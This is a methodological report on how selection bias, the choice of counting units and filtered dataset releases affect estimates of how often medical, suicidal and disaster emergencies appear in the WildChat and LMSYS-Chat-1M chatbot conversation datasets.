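# Selection bias in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M when estimating how often emergencies reach chatbots

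## The two datasets and the question asked of them

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public collections of conversations between people and AI chatbots, each containing about a million conversations. Academic researchers gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by running free chat websites whose visitors agreed to let the operators publish what they typed. Few other sources let outsiders read what large numbers of people write to a chatbot, so researchers now use the two collections to estimate many things, including how often people bring chatbots emergencies such as chest pain, an overdose, a plan for suicide or a flooding house.

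In this report, an emergency conversation is one in which a real person describes a present or imminent danger to their own or someone else's life or health. Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users that involve such an emergency. Counting emergency conversations in a dataset takes work but is feasible. It is much harder to establish whether the resulting prevalence holds for people outside the dataset, such as this year's ChatGPT users.

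### How a conversation got into the file

Both teams faced a shortage of public data on real chatbot conversations. Companies such as OpenAI hold enormous logs of production traffic (the conversations people have with a commercial chatbot in ordinary use) but keep them private. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, attribute this to competition between the companies. They add that few research groups can afford to host a chatbot, and that people have little reason to talk to weak open models when better commercial ones exist. To attract users, the group, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, made a game of comparing models. It ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and regularly published rankings to keep people coming back.

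Visitors to the site did not have to register, but they had to accept terms of use that included consent to the release of their conversations. They could chat with a single model, with two anonymous models picked at random, or side by side with two models they chose. The site offered 25 models between April and August 2023. The team assembled one million conversations from the site's logs, which came from 210,479 IP addresses. It tried to remove conversations containing personal information. It also ran every message through OpenAI's moderation service, an automatic classifier that flags sexual, violent, hateful, harassing or self-harm content, and kept the flagged conversations so that others could study them.

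The conversations in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) came from a simpler page on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service popular with machine-learning developers. A team from Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities paid for access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and offered both models there for free. Visitors needed no account. Before reaching the chat box, they saw a consent form about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then a pop-up that asked them to agree that it "may be published or shared".

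Between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024, the server logged 2,713,695 turns, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. Each request included the whole conversation so far, so the team could link turns by matching that history, the IP address and the browser details. They loosened the match on addresses where necessary, because some people's addresses changed partway through a chat. This produced 1,054,528 conversations. The team held back 14,743 for a separate test of models and released the other 1,039,785, which came from 204,736 IP addresses. (The paper's text also gives the figure as 1,009,245 at one point, but the subtraction and the paper's table support the larger number.) Before release, software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and the team replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that stays the same for the same address without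 revealing it.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25, open and commercial |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Who and where | Hashed IP address, country, state, browser details | Nothing |
| When | Timestamp | Nothing |
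| Other fields | Text, exact model, language, moderation results | Conversation ID, text, model, language, moderation results |

The LMSYS release has no user identifier and no timestamps. Kireyev (2026) needed to group conversations by user for *RAW*, a study of how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, and could do so only in WildChat. Zheng and colleagues could count 210,479 IP addresses in the LMSYS data because they held the logs. Someone who downloads the file cannot work out what share of *users* wrote about an emergency, check whether forty similar messages came from forty people or from one, or find the messages sent on the day a hurricane landed. WildChat allows analysis by user and by date, though it identifies users only approximately, because one person may use several addresses and several people may share one.

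Different studies can use different versions of WildChat because the dataset has kept growing. The largest public release runs to July 2025 and omits conversations flagged as toxic. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses this release to study response times.

### Why anyone wants the number

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who have turned to chatbots in a crisis, treats this use as established but its overall prevalence as unclear. Health researchers already use the two datasets to see what such use looks like. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered both datasets down to 11,000 conversations in which people sought health information, and found mental health among the most common specialties. Estimating how often emergencies reach chatbots goes a step further, and people want that estimate for different purposes.

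People who design safety tests are among those who want to know how often emergencies reach chatbots. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks for health AI. They found 73 that mentioned suicidal thoughts and 36 that mentioned self-harm, together under 0.7% of the total. Most of these came from older forum posts, and only 14 of the 109 were in the newer benchmarks built around dialogue or data from wearable devices. The Apple team calls this a blind spot, and for testing it surely is, since 14 examples are too few to show much about how a chatbot handles a suicidal user. But nobody can tell whether 0.7% is low compared with real use without a figure for real use.

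A test set can contain a much larger share of crises than real traffic does. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) searched about 239,000 texts from 12 public mental-health datasets to assemble 2,252 suitable examples for *Between Help and Harm*. That works well for comparing models. But if a model answers, say, 2% of crisis messages harmfully, estimating how many people that affects requires knowing how many crisis messages arrive. Builders of crisis filters face the same problem. The rarer real crises are, the larger the share of flagged messages that are false alarms, even if the filter is unchanged. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) therefore projects the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are true crises, across a range of assumed crisis rates.

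Developers who train models on WildChat need to know only what is in the file. They can search it directly, so selection bias hardly matters for this purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes taking prompts from WildChat and replacing older models' replies with new ones from GPT-4.1. The breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 302,406 WildChat examples among roughly 2.1 million in the first stage of instruction training. If 5 in 10,000 of the WildChat examples were emergencies, the model would have seen about 150 of them.

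The problem is just as serious when outsiders try to check what companies say about their own traffic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) gives a reason to check. Recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic conversations, although plenty of other evidence shows that people have them. The essay concedes that the companies may have counted them under a broader category, but a reader of the reports can't tell.

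An OpenAI study provides some evidence that WildChat can stand in for private logs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had three newer models write a new final reply to 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared how often each model misbehaved with its rate in ChatGPT after release. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, a respectable result for free data collected years earlier, while estimates from recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75. But the study measured model behavior, and the same model wrote the replies on both sides of each comparison, which probably made the rates more similar. How often users write about emergencies depends on the users, so it could differ more between WildChat and private logs.

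### Selection bias

Selection bias is error that arises because the people or conversations in a dataset differ from the target population (the users and period that the estimate is about) in ways related to what is being measured. Suppose 2,000 of a town's 10,000 adults, or 20%, own a dog. To estimate this share, someone stands at the park gate on a Saturday and asks all the adults who come in whether they own one. That day, 60% of dog owners and 20% of the other adults visit the park, so the count is 1,200 owners and 1,600 others, which gives an estimate of 43%. Even though everyone answered truthfully and was counted correctly, the estimate is more than double the true share, because dog owners were more likely to visit the park.

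A bigger count would reduce only random error, the luck of who happened to turn up. In a town ten times the size, the same method would yield 28,000 answers and the same 43%, because dog owners would still be more likely to turn up.

The classic demonstration with real data comes from the 2016 US presidential election. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng examined what people had told surveys about voting for Donald Trump and found that whether someone answered was very slightly related to how they voted. Meng calculated that, with this small defect, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share about as accurately as a random sample of 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: the more data people have, the surer they are of a wrong answer. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains a counterintuitive part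 of the argument, that for a given defect the error grows with the size of the population. The figure of 400 doesn't apply to chatbots, but commercial chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and the visitors to either website weren't a random sample of them.

### Why rarity makes it worse

In the park, dog owners were three times as likely as other people to enter the count. For chatbot data the matching quantity is the selection ratio: how much likelier an emergency conversation is than any other conversation to end up in the dataset. If the true share is *p* and the ratio is *r*, the dataset will show a share of

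*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

In the dog example, where *p* is 20% and *r* is 3, the formula gives the 43% found above, about twice the true share. The error is less than threefold because dog owners are common enough that overrepresenting them also raises the total substantially. For rare things, the total barely changes, so if *p* is 5 in 10,000 and *r* is still 3, the formula gives about 15 in 10,000, almost three times the true share. If *r* were one third, it would give fewer than 2 in 10,000.

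Very few people can produce such a ratio. At an illustrative rate of five in 10,000, WildChat's 204,736 addresses, each treated as one person, would include about 100 people with an emergency. If another 300 people in crisis had come to the site because it asked for no account, the rate would rise to almost 20 in 10,000. If instead 80 of the 100 had read the consent form and left because their words might appear in public, the rate would fall to about 1 in 10,000. These two rates differ by a factor of about 18, and fewer than 400 people out of 200,000 account for the difference. The same 300 arrivals would change the share of people who ask about programming by only a small fraction of a percentage point, so a dataset can be a decent guide to common uses even if it is a poor guide to emergencies.

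The usual margin of error accounts for chance in sampling but not for selection bias. If 5 in 10,000 conversations were emergencies, a million conversations would contain 500. If each came from a different person, the standard 95% interval would run from about 4.6 to 5.4 in 10,000, which looks precise even if selection bias has skewed the estimate. For much rarer events, chance is also a problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

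### What the makers claim

Zheng and colleagues list "biased user distribution" first among the limitations of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They say that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and that results might not generalize to other people. They similarly warn that some clusters in their chart of topics look like the work of scripts submitting the same template repeatedly. They left repeated and low-quality conversations in the dataset, which their title calls "real-world", to reflect what the site actually received.

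Zhao and colleagues claim that WildChat approximates real use more closely than earlier datasets. This is easy to accept for most of the datasets they compare it with. A model wrote the prompts in Alpaca, experts wrote those in Dolly, and crowd workers wrote those in Open Assistant. The team also trained a small model on each dataset and tested how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The version trained on WildChat did best or close to best. This is good evidence that WildChat is broad, but it tells us little about proportions, since a dataset can include every kind of conversation and still have four times too many of one kind. In the paper's limitations section, the team says it expects mostly users from the IT community, extra visitors from the Reddit forums where people had shared the link, and some who came because the site was anonymous. The Allen Institute for AI repeats the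 warnings about developers and anonymity on the project's web page.

Later researchers have mostly accepted both the claim and the warning. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats WildChat as closer to users' real needs than LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users came largely to evaluate models. Gupta and colleagues think WildChat is probably the best public dataset available, but add that it doesn't represent ChatGPT users. Hicke and Tomlinson reach the firmest conclusion in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compares a later WildChat release with the logs of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found WildChat heavily skewed toward experienced, intensive users and concluded that it does not represent typical conversations between people and chatbots.

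## Setting up the count: definition, unit and release

Two people can search WildChat correctly and still report emergency rates that differ tenfold, because they may have defined an emergency differently, counted different units or used different releases of the dataset. It is best to settle all three before the first search, because researchers who have seen the results may be tempted to pick whichever choice gives the more striking number.

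### What counts as an emergency

A workable test for a medical emergency is whether a nurse on a telephone advice line, knowing only what the person wrote, would tell them to call an ambulance or go to a hospital now. Chest pain with breathlessness or a toddler who has swallowed drain cleaner would pass this test, but a question about cholesterol results wouldn't. The test depends on what the writer knew at the time, so chest pain that later turns out to be heartburn still counts.

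A disaster emergency requires a hazard that is affecting the writer or is about to. Someone who sees water coming under the door qualifies, as does someone deciding whether to obey an evacuation order for tonight. Someone filling in an insurance claim a week after a flood does not, unless they are in a house that is still unsafe. A person trapped and bleeding after an earthquake has both a medical and a disaster emergency, but should add only one to the total.

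Psychiatric emergencies are harder to define, and published definitions disagree. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sort mental health crises into six categories: thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol abuse or withdrawal, and risky behavior. The labels describe acute distress, short-term risk or a search for help in a crisis, so they can include a panic attack, even though panic attacks are usually not dangerous.

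Whether the sentence "I want to die" counts as an emergency depends on the definition. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), which adapts its categories from World Health Organization guidance, gives this sentence as an example of suicidal ideation. The labeling rules in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of safety in mental health chatbots, treat such thoughts as common in therapy. They put a past wish to die at level 1 and a present one at level 2. Levels 3 and 4, which mean an active crisis, require something more, such as planning or preparation. Counting every case of suicidal ideation will therefore give a higher rate than counting only active crises, possibly a much higher one.

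Recording two tiers avoids having to choose between narrow and broad definitions. The narrow tier includes a plan, preparations, an act under way or a stated fear of losing control. The broad tier adds any present wish to die and any recent self-harm. Psychosis or mania belongs in the narrow tier if the person describes a related danger, such as voices telling them to hurt someone. Anyone comparing the result with a company's figure can then use the tier closer to that company's definition.

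### Hard cases

Fiction and role-play do not count unless the writer steps out of the story and speaks as themselves. This rule matters a great deal in these datasets. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, sorted 295,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M by topic and put about 48,000 of them, or 16%, under content creation or role-play, though content creation also includes recipes and marketing copy. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes removing every WildChat conversation that mentions the characters of *Doki Doki Literature Club* to exclude one prolific user's output. The video game's story includes suicide and self-harm, so a keyword search for either could return many false hits from this one user.

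Some people may also present a real emergency as fiction. A request for a farewell letter from a father to his children could come from a novelist or from a father who intends to send it. If nothing else in the conversation shows which, the right label is "unclear".

Homework and exam questions are usually easier to spot. Few people describe themselves or a relative the way a textbook would, as in "A 54-year-old man presents with crushing chest pain." These questions don't count as emergencies, and neither do requests to summarize an article about an overdose.

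A past event counts only if the danger continues. "I took too many painkillers last night" is an emergency even if the writer feels fine, because liver damage from a paracetamol overdose can take days to appear. A suicide attempt in 2019 does not count unless the person is at risk again now. Under similar rules in *Beyond Simulations*, labelers flag recent self-harm that is becoming more frequent or more severe, but not an old habit that the person reports managing or an urge that they are resisting with coping strategies.

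A worried relative's message counts, because the definition covers danger to someone else. These cases are worth marking separately. If a mother writes about her son's overdose, she is the user but he is in danger, so a figure for "users in crisis" might or might not include her.

The hardest case is someone testing the model. A person who types "I have chest pain, what should I do?" to see how a chatbot handles it may write exactly what a patient would write. Testing is likely to be common in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. Sometimes the next message shows that the person was testing, for example by grading the reply. Reading other conversations from the same address can also help in WildChat, but this is impossible in the LMSYS file.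 Without such a clue, the label should again be "unclear", and the result should be a range. If a search finds 60 clear emergencies and 40 unclear ones, the count is 60 to 100.

Written rules need a trial run because people can disagree even on judgments that seem simple. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether chatbot users had completed their main task. The two agreed on 62% of the conversations, and their kappa was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Before an emergency count, two people should independently label the same few hundred candidates and revise the rules based on where they differ.

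### Messages, conversations or users

Suppose a chatbot company's logs for one week contain 200,000 messages sent by 10,000 people across 50,000 conversations. Twenty of these people had an emergency. They discussed it in 25 conversations, and 40 of their messages described the danger.

| Unit | With an emergency | Total | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User active that week | 20 | 10,000 | 20 |
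| Conversation | 25 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Message | 40 | 200,000 | 2 |

All three rates are correct. The rate per user is the highest because someone in crisis also asks about recipes and spreadsheets during the week, and those conversations add to the totals for conversations and messages but not for users. The rate per message is the lowest because many messages, even in a conversation about an overdose, are follow-up questions.

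The rates can also change independently. If one of the 20 people had sent another 160 messages about their situation in the same conversation, the rate per message would have risen from 2 to about 10 in 10,000, and the other two rates would not have changed. The rate per user also depends on the length of the period. If 20 different people have an emergency in each of four weeks, and 16,000 people use the service at some point during those weeks, the monthly rate is 80 in 16,000, or 50 in 10,000. This is higher than the weekly rate only because each person has more time in which to have an emergency.

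Each unit suits a different purpose. A developer of a filter that screens every message needs the rate per message. Someone planning a crisis service needs the rate per user over a stated period. The rate per conversation is the usual compromise, and it requires a rule for when a conversation counts as an emergency. Zheng and colleagues call a conversation unsafe if the moderation service flags any of its messages. The same rule works for emergencies if only the user's messages count, since a chatbot may bring up a suicide hotline when nobody is in danger.

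Published figures mix units too. *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that people made public through share links, has harm labels for both conversations and turns. Its September 2026 page lists 6.15% of conversations as harmful, but only 2.98% of turns. Different models screened the conversations and the turns, so the unit may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone comparing the two figures could easily conclude that harm had doubled or halved.

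LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers or timestamps, so it allows only rates per message and per conversation. Its English portion contains 777,453 conversations and 1,498,473 user messages, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*. If each emergency conversation had only one message describing the danger, the rate per message would be about half the rate per conversation. The dataset stores only complete exchanges, so a last message that got no reply is presumably missing.

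*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses a separate public log from the same website, containing 1,799,991 Chatbot Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The log includes timestamps and a hashed identifier for each voter, but it leaves out the text of the prompts and answers, so nobody can search it for emergencies.

WildChat allows all three units, although a rate per user counts IP addresses rather than people. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing, links conversations that seem to come from one person using several addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson deal with the opposite problem, many people sharing one address. From the WildChat release that runs to July 2025, they excluded addresses associated with more than three countries, states or languages, and addresses with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses,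 fewer than 0.2% of the total, but 677,000 conversations, or 21%.

Even then, a weekly rate per user is risky for the later part of the data. The original WildChat release averaged about five conversations per address, while the later release averages fewer than two, even with the heavy addresses put back. Hicke and Tomlinson found large spikes in both conversations and addresses late in the period. They traced the spikes to "API-like usage", in which many identical templates for jobs such as translation were apparently sent by software. Counting a program's address as a user lowers the rate, because programs don't have medical emergencies. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore analyzed only conversations from before September 2024, which is also a sensible cutoff for estimating a rate per user.

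### When a conversation is not one conversation

Automated and copied prompts can also distort the rate per conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one prompt template that recurs in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. In the later release, Potts and Sudhof (*A paradox of AI fluency*, 2026) found more than 200,000 transcripts that begin by telling the model it is an AI named Zexy in a group chat for Blockman Go, a gaming app. Different people seem to have written the successive messages, and their best guess is that someone was using the free WildChat service to power an online agent. All these transcripts date from April to July 2025. Potts and Sudhof sampled about 1,000 English conversations from each month, and the group chat makes up roughly two-fifths of their sample from those four months.

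A single conversation of this kind may therefore contain the words of several people, one of whom might be in real trouble. A single message may also contain an entire conversation, because some WildChat users pasted an earlier exchange into their first message. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes finding such messages by searching first messages for labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:".

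Schneider and colleagues cut the 777,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M to 295,000 by removing prompts that looked automated. If the original set held 150 emergencies and all of them survived, the smaller denominator would raise the rate from 1.9 to 5.1 per 10,000 conversations. The right rate depends on the target population. Scripts belong in an estimate of what a server receives, but not in an estimate about people.

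People in an emergency also use stock phrases. Schneider and colleagues removed conversations whose first prompts had the same first or last 25 characters. "I have a pain in my chest" is exactly 25 characters long, so two patients who opened with it could be mistaken for a script. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a rule that discards any WildChat conversation whose first message contains a run of seven words found more than 100 times in the collection. "I don't know what to do anymore" is seven words long, so the rule would discard first messages containing it if the phrase were common enough. These rules suit their purposes of studying how people talk to models and training models that imitate users. For an emergency count, it is safer to search the whole file first, check by hand any emergency that resembles a template,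 and only then remove the automated traffic from the denominator.

### Which release

WildChat comes in open, filtered versions and restricted, full versions. The numbers in the filtered versions' names roughly reflect their size before filtering. WildChat-1M holds 837,989 conversations, and WildChat-4.8M, published in August 2025, holds 3,199,860. The full versions have "Full" in their names. To make the open versions, the team removed every conversation flagged as toxic by either OpenAI's moderation service or Detoxify, an open-source classifier for insults, threats, obscenity and similar language.

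| Collection | Full version | Filtered version | Removed as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M (to May 2024) | 1,039,785 | 837,989 | 19% |
| WildChat-4.8M (to July 2025) | about 4.74 million | 3,199,860 | about 33% |

The filtered WildChat-4.8M is still widely used. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of how people scrutinize chatbots' answers, used it in November 2026, and Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Bing Copilot is also based on it.

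For a study of emergencies, this filter selects on the outcome, because whether a conversation stays in the file depends partly on what the researcher wants to count. A count of self-harm flags in the filtered file, for example, will be zero however many flagged conversations the site received. The file can still contain crises that the classifiers missed. A message from someone who says they have given away their dog and put their papers in order may trigger neither classifier and so remain in the file.

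The emergencies that remain after filtering are therefore unrepresentative. For example, a full file of a million conversations might contain 250 suicidal crises and 250 medical emergencies, or 2.5 of each per 10,000. If the classifiers flagged 80% of the suicidal crises, 2% of the medical emergencies and 20% of everything else, the filtered file would keep 50 suicidal crises and 245 medical emergencies among about 800,000 conversations. The suicidal rate would fall to 0.6 per 10,000. The medical rate would rise to 3.1, about five times the suicidal rate, because the filter removed a smaller share of medical emergencies than of ordinary conversations.

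The filtered file alone isn't enough to correct for the filtering, because the correction depends on how many emergencies were among the conversations the classifiers removed. The file does give a lower bound. If a search of the filtered WildChat-4.8M found 200 emergencies, the full version would contain at least 200, or 0.4 per 10,000 conversations. It gives no useful upper bound, because in principle any of the 1.54 million removed conversations could have been an emergency.

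Comparing the two filtered files for a trend is also unsafe, because filtering removed very different shares of their conversations. If the classifiers removed the same share of early conversations in both releases, they must have removed about 36% of the later ones, nearly double the earlier share. The site's users or the classifiers may have changed, and either change could affect how many crisis conversations remain.

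The releases also overlap, so adding their counts would count many emergencies twice. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that 758,979 conversations in the filtered and deduplicated WildChat-4.8M also appear in the filtered WildChat-1M. Removing duplicates within the larger file cuts it from 3,199,860 conversations to 2,869,082. A count should start by removing repeated conversation hashes, the codes that identify identical content.

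It isn't always clear which version a study used. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls WildChat's conversations "unfiltered" and gives the total as 1,039,785, the size of the full version. But it reports 478,498 English conversations, very close to the 474,405 that remain in the filtered version after deduplication. The study probably used the filtered file. This may matter little for a study of how chatbots fail without users noticing, but a reader who used its sample to estimate how common suicidal crises are would be badly misled. Anyone reporting an emergency rate should give the exact file name and the number of rows. If the moderation results show no flags anywhere in the file, it is a filtered version.

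LMSYS-Chat-1M has no such filter, so despite its other weaknesses, it is a better place to look for suicidal crises than the open WildChat files.

### Smaller removals

LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different filter that could matter for emergencies. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained personal information. People in an emergency have good reason to give an address so that help can come, a phone number, or the name of the friend who has stopped breathing. If the team removed 10% of emergency conversations for this reason and 2% of the others, the selection ratio for this step would be 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. That loss would be modest, but the team doesn't report how many conversations it removed, so the real loss could be larger. Each conversation in the release has a redaction flag, so the team probably masked some details as well.

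WildChat's team masked personal details and kept the conversations. This is much better for counting, although it can make labeling harder. With the name gone, a sentence such as "[name] took all her pills" could be about a sister or a character in a story, and a masked street or town may hide where a flood was. (The country and state, which come from the IP address, are still there.)

People can also ask the WildChat team to remove their data, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* notes that the most recent version omits some users who did. They are probably few, but someone who had described a suicide attempt would have more reason than most to ask. Because of these removals, a later download may not reproduce an earlier count exactly, so the download date belongs in the report of any result.

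The WildChat team held back 1.4% of the original conversations for a benchmark, too few to change the emergency rate much. If the true rate was 5 per 10,000 and none of the held-back conversations was an emergency, the rate in the released file would be 5.07 per 10,000. If emergencies were twice as common among the held-back conversations as in the whole collection, it would be 4.93.

| Question | Suitable release | Precaution |
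|---|---|---|
| What share of conversations involve a suicidal crisis or self-harm? | A full WildChat version; LMSYS-Chat-1M as a second source | Do not use the filtered WildChat files |
| What share involve a medical emergency? | A full WildChat version; a filtered one for a rough check | The filter may raise this rate |
| What share of users have an emergency in a given week? | A full WildChat version, up to August 2024 | Addresses only approximate people |
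| Did emergency messages increase during a particular disaster? | A full WildChat version that covers the date | LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates |
| What do crises look like when moderation misses them? | A filtered WildChat version | Gives examples but no overall rate |

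## Who used the two services

Neither website asked visitors for their age, sex, occupation or reason for coming. Researchers have to work out who the visitors were from how they found the sites, what they typed and, for WildChat, where their IP addresses were located. This evidence shows that the visitors differed from ChatGPT's users in several ways, but researchers mostly have to infer how those differences affect emergency rates.

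### Where they came from

People found WildChat on Hugging Face or through links on Reddit. Free GPT-4 was an obvious attraction, since OpenAI charged ChatGPT users $20 a month for it, but many visitors probably wanted something else. Zhao and colleagues report that 76% of the conversations used GPT-3.5, which anyone with a ChatGPT account could already use for free. Some people may have settled for GPT-3.5 because the WildChat team suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 to save money. Gupta and colleagues point out that WildChat required no account and lacked ChatGPT's usual limits on use. They also suggest that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT.

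WildChat's country figures fit the idea that some people used the service because ChatGPT was not offered where they lived. The United States accounts for 21.60% of the data, Russia for 15.55%, China for 10.02% and Hong Kong for 4.62%. The United Kingdom, Germany and France account for between 3% and 4% each, and Japan and Canada for just under 2% each. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, yet these three places supplied 30% of the data. The figures don't show why people there used the service. A developer in Moscow, for example, might have found the page on Hugging Face and used it even if ChatGPT had been available.

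Language is the only clue to where LMSYS-Chat-1M's users were. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of its turns were in English, 2.8% in Russian and 2.5% in Chinese, compared with 53%, 12% and 13% in WildChat. People who couldn't access ChatGPT therefore seem to have been a much smaller part of the LMSYS audience, which makes sense for a site that offered mostly open models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* finds more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat, which fits Zheng and colleagues' description of the LMSYS audience as mostly hobbyists and researchers.

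### What they asked for

Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations and classified the first turn of the English ones with a small model trained to imitate GPT-4's labels. The model labeled 61.9% as "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% as analysis or explaining decisions, 6.7% as coding, 6.3% as factual information and 6.1% as mathematics. The largest category is too broad to be much use because it could include both cover letters and fiction. A separate count by two Washington Post reporters, cited by the programmer Simon Willison in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, gives a clearer picture. In a random sample of 458 queries, 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% homework, 17% searches and other inquiries, 15% work or business, and 7% coding.

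Coding accounts for about 7% in both counts, which is surprisingly low for a site whose makers expected mostly IT people. Hicke and Tomlinson found 14.5% for programming among WildChat's least active users, those who appear on ten days or fewer. Their figure may be higher partly because they weight each user equally, whereas a sample of conversations gives more weight to people who wrote hundreds of stories. They also used the later filtered release, which excludes a lot of sexual fiction and so raises the share of everything else.

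Zheng and colleagues took a larger sample, the user prompts from 100,000 random English conversations, and dropped any prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. Software sorted the rest into 20 clusters of similar prompts, and GPT-4 described each cluster from the 100 prompts nearest its center. Five clusters concerned coding and software, and the team says these made up the majority of questions. Three others contained unsafe topics.

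This method cannot measure how common emergencies are. If 5 in 10,000 conversations were emergencies, the sample would include about 50, far too few to form their own cluster when a typical cluster holds thousands of prompts. The length limit would also remove some of the most urgent messages, such as "I think he's having a stroke", which has only 28 characters.

Health questions in general are common enough to compare. Hicke and Tomlinson found that health and medicine made up 4.7% of conversations among WildChat's least active users and 6.5% among the equivalent users of Bing Copilot. If emergencies were underrepresented to the same degree, the selection ratio would be about 0.7. That assumption is doubtful, because someone who has taken an overdose is in a different position from someone who asks about vitamins. Bing Copilot is also an imperfect stand-in for ChatGPT, because people reached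 it through a search engine and 62% of its conversations at the start of the study period were simple factual lookups.

### How ChatGPT's users compare

The best public account of ChatGPT's users comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The paper uses software to classify a representative sample of conversations. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports 1.5 million conversations and 700 million weekly users.

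ChatGPT's early users were mostly men. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, OpenAI found that 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reports that about 80% had masculine names in 2022, and that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in OpenAI's study. Nobody has comparable figures for the two public datasets. Their users were probably also mostly young men, given where people found the sites, but so were many ChatGPT users in 2023. Differences in age and sex may therefore bias an estimate about ChatGPT in 2023 less than one about ChatGPT now.

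OpenAI reports that by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. None of the nine places in WildChat's country table is a poor country.

Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression each make up a small share. OpenAI also sorts messages by intent. Users ask for information or advice in 49% of messages, give the chatbot a task in 40%, and express something, such as a feeling, in 11%.

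The study excludes business and education accounts, people under 18 and people who use ChatGPT without logging in, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. These groups might matter when estimating how often emergencies reach chatbots. People who don't log in are probably most like WildChat's users, so leaving them out may exaggerate the difference between the two services.

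Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*. They applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 Australian conversations from the later WildChat release and compared the results with OpenAI's published worldwide figures. They also labeled 8,000 conversations from each of four other countries as work-related or not, counting study as work.

The work shares allow a rough calculation. If emergencies come up only in non-work conversations, and are equally common in those conversations on every service, a service's emergency rate is proportional to its share of non-work conversations.

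| Traffic | Related to work | Implied emergency rate (ChatGPT = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, China | 83.8% | 0.26 |
| WildChat, Australia | 61.1% | 0.62 |
| WildChat, Canada | 53.0% | 0.75 |
| WildChat, United States | 51.0% | 0.78 |
| WildChat, United Kingdom | 40.9% | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT, worldwide | 37.3% | 1 |

The first column of figures is measured, while the second is inferred from a shaky assumption, because non-work conversations also differ between the services. Practical guidance, the category that includes health and self-care, makes up 31.3% of non-work use on ChatGPT but 7.7% in the Australian WildChat data. Personal requests for practical guidance are about 20% of all use on ChatGPT and 3% in Australian WildChat. Someone asking what to do about their own chest pain would probably fall into this category, so medical emergencies could be more underrepresented than the table implies.

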